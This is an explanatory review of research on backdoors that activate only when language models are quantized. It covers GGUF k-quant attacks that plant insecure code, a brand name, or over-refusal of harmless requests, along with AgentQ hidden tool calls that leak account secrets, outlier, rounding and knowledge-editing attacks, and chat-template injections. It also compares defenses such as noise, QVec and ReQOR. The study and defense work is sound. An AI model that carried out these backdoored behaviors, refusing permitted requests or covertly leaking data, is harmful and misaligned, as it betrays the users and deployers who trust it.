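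For simple formats with evenly spaced values, Egashira and colleagues prove that a widened interval stays within the exact range. For k-quants they have only experimental support. Full widening gave 65.3% of Llama's weights some room to move, but random moves then changed up to 26.7% of the dequantized values. The insecure-code attack still worked with that many changes, but the brand-name and refusal attacks did not. A milder widening gave 38.6% of the weights room to move and changed at most 7.6% of the values.

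### Results for insecure code, a planted brand name and refusals

The researchers attacked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They targeted five GGUF quantization types one at a time (Q2_K, Q3_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and Q6_K), and then those five together with Q3_K_S, Q3_K_L, Q4_K_S and Q5_K_S in a single model.

The researchers planted three behaviors, each in a separate model. For insecure code, they took a training set of secure and insecure programs and swapped the labels, then restored the labels for the removal stage. They tested the result on Python tasks where it is easy to introduce one of four well-known security holes, such as letting a website visitor send commands to a database, and checked the programs with GitHub's CodeQL scanner. For the planted brand name, they counted the answers that mentioned McDonald's. For over-refusal, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the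 model had turned down a harmless request with a plausible excuse.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the attack targeted one type at a time.

| Type | Secure code, attacked model in full precision | Secure code, attacked model quantized | Secure code, original model quantized | Brand name, attacked model quantized | Refusals, attacked model quantized |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
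| Q2_K | 100.0% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 29.3% |
| Q3_K_M | 100.0% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 78.1% | 25.3% |
| Q4_K_M | 99.9% | 20.0% | 70.1% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Q5_K_M | 99.7% | 17.9% | 72.9% | 84.6% | 21.7% |
| Q6_K | 100.0% | 19.0% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

In full precision, the attacked models mentioned the brand in at most 0.7% of answers and refused at most 1.7% of requests. When they were quantized to Q4_K_M, the most popular type, the share of their code that was secure fell from 99.9% to 20.0%, brand mentions rose from 0.6% to 86.9% of answers, and refusals rose from 1.4% to 24.2% of requests.

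Ordinary rounding damage cannot explain this drop, because the original Llama wrote secure code 71.5% of the time in full precision and 70.1% at Q4_K_M. The attacked model at Q4_K_M wrote secure code about 50 percentage points less often than the original at Q4_K_M. Its drop from its own full-precision version was larger, about 80 points, because the removal training had made that version much more secure than Meta's original, which also makes it more attractive to programmers.

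Users who chose a larger, more precise file to stay closer to the original model would have gained hardly any protection. The intervals shrink as the number of bits rises, and at Q6_K they averaged about a quarter of their width at Q4_K, but the share of secure code still fell to 19.0%.

Standard benchmarks would not expose the attack either. At Q4_K_M, the insecure-code model scored 64.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original scored 65.0%. The insecure-code model solved more of the programming problems in HumanEval, 36.5% against 32.4%. Honest quantization also lowers scores slightly. Kurt found that the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over five benchmarks fell from 69.5% to 68.1% when it was honestly quantized to Q3_K_M.

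Users would notice some of the three behaviors more easily than others. They would soon abandon a model that mentions McDonald's in most of its answers. They might mistake a model that refuses a quarter of harmless requests for a good model that was poorly compressed. The insecure code is the most worrying, because it runs normally and few people check model-written code for vulnerabilities.

The attack also worked on the smaller models. At Q4_K_M, the share of secure code fell to 12.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, while the brand name appeared in 40.2% and 59.9% of answers. The attack was hard to apply only where honest quantization had already ruined the model, as with Qwen2.5-3B at Q2_K, which scored zero on every benchmark without any attack.

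### The headline figures

Egashira and colleagues report in their abstract that quantized copies differed from full-precision ones by 88.7 points for insecure code, 85.0 for the brand name and 30.1 for refusals. These are the largest differences from the attack on nine types at once, and each comes from a different type (Q3_K_S, Q5_K_S and Q3_K_L respectively).

Results for the other types varied widely. In the all-at-once attack on Llama, the quantized copies wrote secure code 11.3% to 44.4% of the time and mentioned the brand in 23.9% to 85.9% of answers. At Q4_K_M the figures were 36.1% and 77.1%, so the all-at-once attack was still strong there, but somewhat weaker than the dedicated one.

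Another problem is that the refusal figure rests on a rate of 31.7% at Q3_K_L in the paper's main table, while the appendix gives 1.0% for the same test. The tables differ in the same way for Q3_K_S, Q4_K_S and Q5_K_S. The main table is more likely to be right. In the appendix, the benchmark scores beside these four refusal rates are identical to those of the brand-name model, so those rows probably contain results for the wrong model. The main table's rates for the four types are also close to its rates for the other five, on which the tables agree.

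### What freezing contributes

Egashira and colleagues repeated the brand-name attack on Llama with different sets of weights frozen. The table shows what share of the quantized copy's answers mentioned the brand.

| Weights frozen during removal training | Q4_K_M | Q5_K_M | Q6_K |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 4.7% | 1.7% | 57.1% |
| Largest and smallest in each subblock | 9.2% | 3.1% | 65.2% |
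| Subblocks that determine the shared multipliers | 50.1% | 32.3% | 65.8% |
| Both | 78.1% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

Without freezing, the attack nearly fails at Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M because a shift in a shared multiplier changes dequantized values throughout the superblock. At Q4_K_M, random moves within the intervals altered 98.0% of dequantized values with nothing frozen, but only 5.7% with the multipliers protected. Q6_K is less sensitive because it has no minimums, which makes its search simpler.

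The 78.1% for Q4_K_M conflicts with the 86.9% in the main results. It matches the main results' figure for Q3_K_M, so someone may have copied the wrong row. The conclusion would be the same with either number.

This experiment suggests that the attack depends on fairly specific details of the tool. If llama.cpp chose its multipliers differently, an attacker using the current method might fail until they had studied the new code. Because the code is public, the change would probably only delay them.

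### Undoing safety training

Egashira and colleagues tested whether quantization could undo the training that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. They trained four chat models to comply with such requests, then trained the full-precision versions to refuse again while keeping the weights within the error-based intervals. They gave the models 300 harmful instructions, rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and counted the answers that scored 4 or 5.

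| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 10.7% | 14.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

Before quantization, both attacked Llama models looked safer than Meta's originals. A company that compared the full-precision versions on safety would have chosen the attacked one. The models' general knowledge hardly changed, and the quantized copies refused harmless requests no more often than the originals did.

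People who want a model without refusals can already download one openly, so this attack matters mostly to those who want the refusals, such as a business that deploys a small model for its customers.

### How far the results carry over to real uploads

The researchers quantized the models themselves, using the k-quant algorithm from one fixed release of llama.cpp. This is mostly a fair substitute for an honest volunteer, who would run the same algorithm, but many real quantizers also supply an importance matrix. The experiments used the default weighting, which the tool computes from the model's weights alone. An importance matrix would change which errors count most, and therefore which scales the algorithm chooses. The attacker could not predict the matrix exactly, because the quantizer chooses the sample text used to compute it. Using one might weaken the attack, but this would need testing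 because the attack already tolerates some changed values.

Mixing quantization types within a file probably gives little protection. The all-at-once attack keeps each weight within limits for all five routines, so it should not matter much which of them a quantizer picks for a given layer. The experiments did not cover i-quants, a separate GGUF family, but the method transferred in part to HQQ and GPTQ, two formats outside GGUF. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization largely undid the attack.

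None of the attacked models had more than 8 billion weights, so the experiments don't show how well the attack would work on the much larger models that people also run quantized. The attack showed no sign of weakening with size over the range tested. The brand-name attack at Q4_K_M was strongest on the largest model, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

Later work has extended the idea mainly on the simpler formats. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) applies a different training method to them. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) attacks models of up to 9 billion weights that call software tools, using NF4, FP4 and 8-bit integers rather than GGUF. The model misbehaves only if it has been quantized and the input contains a trigger. With the most effective format for each model and task, the attack succeeded on 76% to 100% of triggered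 inputs, and it never succeeded in full precision. If the same were possible in GGUF, it would remove the main practical weakness of the 2025 attacks, which is that the quantized model misbehaves so often that someone is likely to notice.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper reports such an attack outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because finding one would require testing the quantized file itself for the particular misbehavior. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that Hugging Face and similar sites did not test how uploaded models behave once quantized, and urged them to start.

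## Experiments on GPTQ, AWQ and other formats, and the defences tested

Re-packagers also publish models quantized with GPTQ and AWQ, so a user worried by the GGUF results might switch to one of these. In 2025, switching would have helped somewhat. When Egashira and colleagues tried their error-based intervals on GPTQ, the attacked model wrote secure code 96.0% of the time in full precision and 42.6% of the time once quantized, but the planted brand name hardly appeared. The method also only partly worked on HQQ, which searches for good scales without using sample text.

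On GGUF too, the insecure-code attack survived changes to the dequantized values that defeated the McDonald's brand-name attack, and GPTQ may well disturb an attacked model about as much. Such changes protect programmers poorly, because a model that writes insecure code more than half the time is dangerous even if the brand-name attack fails.

### A hidden tool call that survives AWQ but not GPTQ

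Later experiments by Liu and Yan help explain why GPTQ is the harder target. Their attack, AgentQ, makes a quantized model call a software tool the attacker chooses, such as one that sends out diagnostic data. Software often runs these calls without human approval, so no one has a chance to question the output first.

Liu and Yan first tried the 2024 method unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B. The quantized copy called the attacker's tool as intended, but on ordinary requests it made about five tool calls where it should have made one, and anyone who tested it would have given up on it. They therefore planted the behavior only in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, because changes to the last third did the most damage to ordinary tool use. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they trained separately and then merged into the model.

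AgentQ trained the behavior out of the full-precision model while keeping the weights within limits for LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 at once. Its success rates of 76% to 100% on triggered prompts are for the most effective of the three formats in each case. That format varied with the model and the task, so a user could not avoid the attack by ruling out any one format. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent leaked each secret account value through an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts, while the full-precision version never did so in 100.

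The trigger may matter less than these results suggest. Liu and Yan also ran one 9-billion-weight model as two services that differed only in precision, and gave both the attacker's tool and three harmless ones. When they asked for the return on an investment, the NF4 service did the calculation and then called the attacker's tool nine times. It misbehaved in all ten runs, although the request contained no trigger. The main benchmark missed this because its untriggered prompts never listed the attacker's tool as available. Such a model would do more harm in practice, but its owner would also notice sooner. The result is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which a quantized agent received a clean tool result 30 times and never misbehaved.

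In a small follow-up experiment, AgentQ succeeded on 87% of triggered prompts under AWQ and on none under GPTQ. AWQ uses sample text to set its scales, then rounds each weight independently, so a weight that stays within its permitted range keeps its code. GPTQ adjusts later weights to cancel earlier errors, so a weight's code also depends on its neighbors.

Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and two neighboring weights are 0.34 and 0.53. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, which loses 0.04. In the simplest case, it adds the whole loss to the second weight, making it 0.57, and rounds that to 0.6. While training out the bad behavior, the attacker moves the first weight from 0.34 to 0.31, which still rounds to 0.3 because it is well inside the range of 0.25 to 0.35. But the loss is now only 0.01, so the second weight becomes 0.54 and rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.6, even though the attacker never changed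 it. Across billions of weights, these small shifts make the quantized copy differ from the malicious one.

GPTQ does not remove the malicious behavior. Liu and Yan's model still misbehaved when they applied GPTQ before training the behavior out of the full-precision version. The attack failed only because, after that training, the full-precision version no longer quantized to the malicious one. They think an attacker could extend the method by calculating limits that account for GPTQ's error feedback, but leave this to future work.

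### Large weights that wipe out their neighbors

An attacker can avoid the problem by not trying to preserve the codes. In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) instead placed a few very large weights, or outliers, in chosen blocks. Many quantization methods set a block's step size from its largest weight, so one outlier can make the step too coarse for the block's other weights.

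In a simple 4-bit scheme, the codes run from −7 to 7 and the step is the largest absolute weight in a block divided by 7. If that weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 gets the code 2. If the attacker adds an outlier of 7.0, the step becomes 1.0, and the 0.2 rounds to zero along with every other weight in the block whose absolute value is below 0.5. The attacker can therefore predict which weights quantization will set to zero, and can prepare a model that behaves badly only after they are zeroed.

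GPTQ's error feedback offers little protection against the outlier attack. It can add up the losses from several weights rounded to zero and push a later one from 0 to 1.0, which repairs some of the damage on average. But it cannot store 0.2, because the block can now represent only multiples of 1.0. AgentQ fails if many codes shift by one, whereas the outlier attack needs only a large, predictable loss of detail in the right places.

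*Widening the Gap* reports high success rates on AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's i-quants across three attack scenarios, and describes its attack as the first to work consistently on methods this sophisticated. The i-quants, which the 2025 experiments left out, choose their rounding using sample text. Older GGUF types, such as Q8_0, round by a fixed rule, so the exact limits of the 2024 attack should in principle work on them. Attacks already work on k-quants too, so no main family of GGUF types now looks safe merely because of how it rounds.

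*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) later reproduced the attack on three combinations of model and behavior, including one with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behavior appears, was zero at full precision and averaged 68.17% after quantization. That average covers only the eight configurations in which the attack worked, so it doesn't measure how often an attempted attack succeeds.

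Liu and Yan compared models attacked with AgentQ to clean ones on four statistics, including the share of weights close to a rounding boundary, and found practically no difference. A weight ten times larger than its neighbors should be easier to find, although ordinary language models also contain some unusually large weights.

### Choosing a format the attacker did not expect

A user might also escape the attack if the attacker prepared for a different format. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested this on two of Meta's translation models in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. They trained the models to swap "friend" and "enemy" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, but only after quantization with LLM.int8(). They then quantized the models in other formats instead.

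The results depended heavily on the model. NLLB-200 swapped the terms 84.0% of the time under LLM.int8(), 46.3% under NF4 and 5.1% under FP4, although NF4 and FP4 both use four bits per weight. M2M100's rate fell from 86.4% under LLM.int8() to about 6% in every 4-bit format. Two small language models that the researchers had trained to give political summaries a right-wing slant lost nearly all of that slant in the other formats. Some caution is warranted, because NLLB-200's rate under LLM.int8() was only 56.0% in another experiment in the same paper.

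A format the attacker didn't expect therefore hinders the attack, but the attacker can adapt. When Dardini and colleagues left NLLB-200's embeddings and output layer (the parts that turn words into numbers and back) out of the final training stage, its rate under NF4 rose from 46.3% to 71.8%. The same change barely helped with M2M100. An attacker can also target several formats at once, as AgentQ did with three and the GGUF attack did with nine.

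*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an attack that works without modifying the main model. The attacker publishes only a LoRA adapter, which the user loads alongside a trusted model, such as one released by Meta. The attacker trains the adapter to react to the difference between the model's full-precision and quantized weights. In full precision, the difference is zero and the adapter works as advertised. On a quantized copy, an adapter for content moderation might label forbidden requests as safe.

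The training covers several kinds of quantization, including error-feedback methods like GPTQ and methods like AWQ that set scales from sample text. The paper reports that the attack worked with five methods and carried over to settings the attacker had not trained on. A clean quantized copy of a clean model can therefore activate a malicious adapter from someone else, and neither the developer nor the re-packager could find anything wrong with their own files.

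### Noise, QVec and other changes to the rounding

Switching formats is an unreliable defense, so several groups have tried to block the attack during quantization. Their defenses all rely on the full-precision model behaving well, which lets the defender use it as a guide without knowing what the attacker planted or whether the model is poisoned.

The simplest defence adds a small random number to every weight before rounding. The attacker has set the weights so that they will round to the malicious values, and the noise makes some of them round to different values instead. The amount of noise is hard to choose, because the attack still works if there is too little and the model stops working if there is too much.

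*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) tested this defence on small image classifiers, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. Noise at 0.001 left attack success rates between 5.8% and 28.0%, depending on the classifier and the set of images. Noise at 0.01 cut one classifier's accuracy from 49.7% to 1.3%. On another, it left an attack success rate of 43.1%, compared with 6.8% at 0.001.

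Seo and colleagues found much the same on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Noise of 0.01 lowered MMLU scores to around 25%, the level expected from guessing among four answers, while noise of 0.0001 left attack success rates of up to 47.6%. They object that a defender can find the right level only by checking whether the attack still works, which requires knowing the attack. That is fair in general, but a quantizer who knew nothing about the attack would still have a decent default in 0.001, which did reasonably well on all four models and was the level the 2024 attack paper had settled on.

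Yang and colleagues replace the random push with a calculated one. Their defense, QVec, quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, shifts the original weight part of that distance the other way and then quantizes again:

new weight = old weight − α × (quantized value − old weight)

With α = 0.3 and a step of 0.1, the weight 0.34 would round to 0.30, an error of −0.04, so QVec raises it by 0.012 to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. The weight 0.32 rises only to 0.326 and still rounds to 0.3. On an evenly spaced grid, this correction changes the quantized value of any weight whose rounding error is more than about 38% of a step. If the errors are evenly spread, that is nearly a quarter of all weights. QVec therefore rounds the weights closest to a rounding boundary to the farther grid value, which is effective against the attack but reduces accuracy.

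In tests by Yang and colleagues under LLM.int8(), QVec reduced the planted brand name from 92.9% of Gemma-2B's answers to 0.07%, and raised the share of secure code from StarCoder-1B from 2.7% to 77%. Noise raised the secure-code share to only 48.4%, which Yang and colleagues say is not enough against the insecure-code attack. But the attacked StarCoder wrote secure code just 49% of the time in full precision, so noise undid nearly all of the damage from quantization. It also undid most of the damage under FP4 and NF4. QVec still has an advantage on this test, but a smaller one than the raw percentages suggest.

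Two other defenses also target rounding. As Seo and colleagues describe them, FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors, while QuantGuard learns which way to round each weight by training on 1,000 ordinary examples. QuantGuard needs no information about the attack but takes more computation than the others. FlipGuard's designers, like QVec's, chose their settings by measuring how well the attack succeeded, which a quantizer who only suspects a model can't do.

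### How ReQOR restores part of the full-precision computation

ReQOR, the defense that Seo and colleagues propose, corrects each layer's output without changing the quantized weights. To find out what quantization has changed, the defender has the quantized model answer 50 ordinary prompts and records each layer's inputs. The defender then feeds those inputs to both the quantized layer and its full-precision original, and subtracts one output from the other.

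Using the same input for both is important because, if each model ran separately, rounding in earlier layers would make the inputs to a late layer differ, and the defender could not tell which layer was responsible.

Each subtraction gives a list of thousands of differences, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The arrows do not point evenly in every direction. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, ranks the directions by how much of the difference lies along them. ReQOR keeps the top directions and restores the full-precision result there:

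repaired output = quantized output + P(full-precision output − quantized output)

The projection P keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. If P kept every direction, the layer would give exactly its full-precision output. For the layers that ReQOR repairs, the added term is linear in the input, so the defender can calculate its weights in advance and store them as two narrow matrices, in the same form as a LoRA adapter. The person who runs the model needs the quantized file and this adapter, but not the original weights.

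Seo and colleagues tested two versions. The full version keeps every direction that the 50 prompts revealed. It made the quantized models about 74% larger on average, though they were still half the size of the 32-bit originals. The smaller version keeps 32 directions per layer and made the models about 3% larger.

In one test, an attacked Qwen2.5-3B mentioned the planted brand in 76.4% of answers. Repairing the top 32 directions reduced the rate to zero, while repairing 32 random directions from the same set only reduced it to 64.3%. The attack seems to act through a few large changes in each layer, and those changes appear even on harmless prompts.

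ReQOR's mathematics is less novel than its use. Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ReQOR gives the same correction as QERA, an existing method for recovering accuracy lost to quantization. QERA normally takes its measurements from the full-precision model. When Seo and colleagues took them from the quantized model's own answers instead, one attack's success rate after QERA fell from 6.67% to zero. Existing tools for improving quantized models might therefore also remove some hidden behavior if run this way.

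### Comparing the defenses

Seo and colleagues compared the defenses on three attacks that keep weights within limits. The first is the 2024 method of Egashira and colleagues. The second, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers. The third, from *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), is designed to survive later fine-tuning. Each attack could plant a brand name, make the model refuse harmless requests or make it comply with harmful ones.

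The table's second column gives the worst result among all combinations of model, attack and behavior, after averaging over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The third column gives the change in MMLU relative to the same quantized models without a defense, as a range over the four models.

| Defense | Highest success rate left, three older attacks | Change in MMLU (points) | Average success rate left, outlier attack |
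| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 100.00% | | 68.17% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.89% | −2.68 to +0.72 | 58.67% |
| QVec | 6.22% | −11.44 to −4.87 | 65.58% |
| FlipGuard | 33.11% | −2.86 to −0.38 | not tested |
| QuantGuard | 63.00% | −0.30 to +1.41 | 69.42% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.78% | +0.50 to +2.31 | 6.92% |
| ReQOR, full | 11.34% | +0.89 to +3.20 | 0.33% |

Plain noise did about as well as ReQOR against the older attacks. QVec suppressed them most evenly but reduced the model's general knowledge the most. Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 throughout, whereas QVec's designers, Yang and colleagues, adjust it for each model, so QVec might do better with their tuning. QuantGuard's 63.00% comes from one attack, which made Gemma-2-2B comply with harmful requests, and in every other case it left less than 4%. ReQOR's main advantage here is that it made the quantized models more accurate,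 as expected of a method that restores some of the original computation.

Full ReQOR clearly failed under LLM.int8() against an attack that made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmless requests. It left refusals at 30.67%, compared with 29.33% for noise and only 1.33% for QuantGuard. This failure is hard to see in ReQOR's average of 11.34%, because its rates under NF4 and FP4 were much lower.

The defenses differ far more against the outlier attack, because noise, QVec and QuantGuard all leave the coarse step in place. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.2 in a block with a step of 1.0 would have to reach 0.5 before it stopped rounding to zero. Noise of 0.001 is far too small to do that, and QVec with α = 0.3 moves the weight only to 0.26. QuantGuard can only round the weight to 0 or 1.0, neither of which is close to 0.2. Seo and colleagues give a similar explanation for QuantGuard's failure. ReQOR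 stores its correction separately from the quantized weights, at higher precision, so the step size does not limit it.

### What a quantizer can do and a user cannot

All of these defenses need the full-precision weights. A re-packager has them and could run ReQOR on every upload, not just suspicious ones, since Seo and colleagues found that it did not reduce the usefulness of clean models. Someone who has downloaded only the quantized file has no original to compare it with. Dequantizing the file gives weights that are already malicious, and a little noise added to them would mostly disappear when the user rounded them again. Liu and Yan call repair without the full-precision weights an open problem.

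A user could download the developer's original model and quantize it locally with one of these defenses. This would work for a small model, but someone with the hardware and patience to do it has little need for a re-packager.

The defenses would also be somewhat inconvenient for re-packagers. If a quantizer adds noise, others cannot reproduce the file unless the quantizer publishes the random numbers or the seed that generated them. ReQOR produces a second component that must be distributed with the model, and a program that loaded the quantized file without it would run the unrepaired version.

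It is also unclear how well the newer defenses would work on the files that re-packagers mostly publish. Yang and colleagues' language-model tests and Seo and colleagues' main comparison used LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, which users often apply themselves. Of the defenses described here, only noise has been reported to work on GGUF k-quants. That result comes from the 2025 experiments and was against error-based intervals rather than outliers. ReQOR's method does not depend on how a format rounds, so it could plausibly work on GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ, but this needs testing, as do models larger than 7 billion weights.

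Attackers have not yet had much chance to adapt to ReQOR, which learns which directions to repair from ordinary prompts. An attacker could try to train a model whose quantized layers behave almost normally on such prompts and go wrong only on others. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks of this kind. They also did not test AgentQ, which is a natural starting point for such an attack because it uses a trigger.

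The defenses assume that whoever quantizes the model is honest. Yang and colleagues say QVec does not apply to a model processed with an attacker's quantization tool, and a dishonest re-packager could leave the defense out.

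## Experiments in which the re-packager is the attacker

A dishonest re-packager can start from a sound model and tamper with it while making the copy, so even the most popular models are possible targets. Unlike the attacker studied by Egashira and colleagues, who has to persuade people to adopt a new model, a re-packager can alter Meta's own Llama and upload the result as a quantized copy with an accurate link to the original.

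| | Attacker who publishes an original | Dishonest re-packager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-precision weights | Trains them | Starts from the developer's, and can retrain a copy |
| Rounding and scales | Has to predict them | Chooses them |
| Sample text for calibration | Has no say | Chooses it |
| Chat template | Writes one, which the conversion script copies | Can rewrite it in every file |

The re-packager also doesn't need to make a poisoned full-precision model look harmless, which was the hardest part of the earlier attacks. The disadvantage is that anyone can quantize the clean original, such as Llama, and compare the result with the re-packager's file. In the earlier attacks the original was itself poisoned, so quantizing it again would produce much the same bad file.

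### Rounding weights the wrong way

With a step of 0.1, ordinary rounding turns a weight of 0.26 into 0.3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, describe an attack called QuRA that sometimes picks 0.2 instead. QuRA never retrains the model. It plants a hidden behavior purely by deciding which weights to round up and which to round down:

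1. It designs a trigger. For pictures, this is a small patch whose pixels it adjusts until the model already leans toward the label the attacker wants. For text, it is a fixed phrase at the start.
2. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in the weight would affect the model's answers to triggered examples. This tells it which rounding direction helps the attacker. A similar calculation on ordinary examples tells it which direction preserves accuracy.
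3. Where the two directions agree, it fixes the weight that way. Where they conflict, it rounds a small share of the weights in the attacker's favor, choosing those that help the attack most for the least loss of accuracy.
4. It rounds the remaining weights so that each layer's output on ordinary examples stays close to the original. In the last layer, it also pushes triggered examples toward the attacker's label.

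In one test, a VGG-16 image classifier quantized to 4 bits gave the attacker's label to every triggered picture. Its ordinary accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 64.1% after honest quantization. BERT, an early language model, gave the attacker's label to between 85% and 100% of triggered texts, depending on the task. QuRA needed only 512 unlabeled pictures for the smaller image tests. Careful choice of weights was essential, since the attack success rate fell from 87.8% to 2.1% when Chen and colleagues fixed weights at random on another classifier.

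The attack is weaker at 8 bits because the rounding steps are about sixteen times smaller than at 4 bits, so rounding a weight the wrong way changes it much less. In one 8-bit test, a ResNet-18 classifier gave the attacker's label to only 35.1% of triggered pictures. In another, it did so for 95.3%, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 53.4% after honest quantization, which any user would notice. ViT, a small image model, still gave the attacker's label to at least 98% of triggered pictures at 8 bits, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nearly all current language models are transformers, as ViT is, so 8-bit files may not be much safer.

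Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger. It flagged seven of nine attacked image classifiers, but none after they changed how QuRA designs its trigger. They suggest that a defender who has the full-precision weights look for rounding errors larger than quantization should produce. Simple rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, so if the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.29 stored as 0.2 would stand out. Such an error would not prove an attack by itself, because GPTQ also moves some weights this far when it compensates for earlier errors.

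QuRA shows that an attacker needs to control only quantization. Chen and colleagues go too far in saying that earlier attackers had to control both training and quantization, since Egashira and colleagues controlled only training.

### Changing what a few tokens mean to the model

QuRA's test models are much smaller than a modern chat model. In April 2026 the same group published *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack for larger models. *LLMQuA* names three obstacles that stop QuRA from working on them directly. The sample text used in quantization is small and unrelated to the attacker's goal, so it offers few examples to poison. Quantization tools also work on one layer at a time, which hides how a change will affect the whole model. The tools also don't provide the gradients that QuRA uses to choose its rounding directions.

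LLMQuA gets around these obstacles with knowledge editing, a set of techniques for changing a particular association in a model, such as which city is a country's capital, without retraining it. The general idea is easiest to see in a single layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Let *a* be the input that the layer receives for one token and *b* the input for another. To make the model treat the first token as if it were the second, an editor looks for an altered matrix Ŵ such that

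Ŵa ≈ Wb, while Ŵx ≈ Wx for ordinary inputs x.

Both conditions concern the output of one layer, so an attacker can check them by running a few examples through the model, without gradients or knowledge of later layers. Each pair of tokens provides a separate condition, so the attacker doesn't need a large training set.

LLMQuA uses a few pairs of source and target tokens. It changes the quantized weights directly so that each source token takes on its target's meaning inside the model. It also adjusts each layer's quantization parameters to keep the distribution of the layer's outputs close to what it was before, which limits the damage to the model's other behavior.

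Chen and colleagues tested LLMQuA in two scenarios. In the first, the model moderates content and the attacker wants forbidden material to pass. LLMQuA reduced accuracy by up to 67.91% on samples that the model had previously classified correctly. In the second, the model refused over 90% of the harmless queries that the attacker targeted. On average, the attack reduced the model's general usefulness only negligibly.

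The moderation attack is more worrying because a website that filters posts with a poisoned model may not notice what gets through unless someone reviews the approved posts by hand. Users who meet constant refusals from the other attack will try another file. Many of the defenses that Chen and colleagues tried did not detect LLMQuA reliably, and others substantially raised computing or operating costs.

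A re-packager who quantizes the model themselves doesn't face the obstacles that LLMQuA was built to overcome. They have the full-precision weights, can calculate gradients and can gather as much data as they like, so they could fine-tune Llama to misbehave and then quantize it in the normal way. Egashira and colleagues start their attack with this kind of fine-tuning, and a re-packager could skip the later stages. LLMQuA is more useful to someone who has little computing power, or who wants to hide malicious code in a tool that other people run.

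### Altering the template and leaving the weights alone

The easiest attack leaves the weights unchanged. In July 2025, Pillar Security, a company that sells software for detecting malicious model files, demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, changed the chat template in a GGUF copy of the model and repackaged the file. When a user asked for a web page, the template inserted a hidden instruction, and the model added a malicious script to the page. The model answered other requests normally.

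The trigger can be any phrase the attacker expects users to type. When it appears, the template puts the attacker's instruction in the system message, ahead of any directions from the person running the model. Chat models are trained to give system messages high priority, so the model usually follows the instruction. Without the phrase, the template produces the same text as the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in a template that may have hundreds.

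Phi-4-mini was a convenient choice because it needs a special template to call software tools, so an unusual template looks normal. Fogel considers simpler models less risky because programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama can often use a built-in template for them.

Users would have had trouble checking the templates themselves. Fogel found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the popular Q4_K_M file. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate change. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing trusted ones, which is a weak answer because its own model browser did not show templates.

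### Tests on 18 models

Pillar Security and researchers at Fujitsu together tested the method on 18 models, because a demonstration on one model doesn't show that it works generally. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered seven model families and sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers ran each model with both the clean and altered templates, with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the template from that of the phrase.

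In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and the researchers asked the model 500 questions under each condition. In another, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct answers, clean template | Correct answers, altered template and trigger | Attacker's link included, altered template and trigger |
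| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% | 91% |

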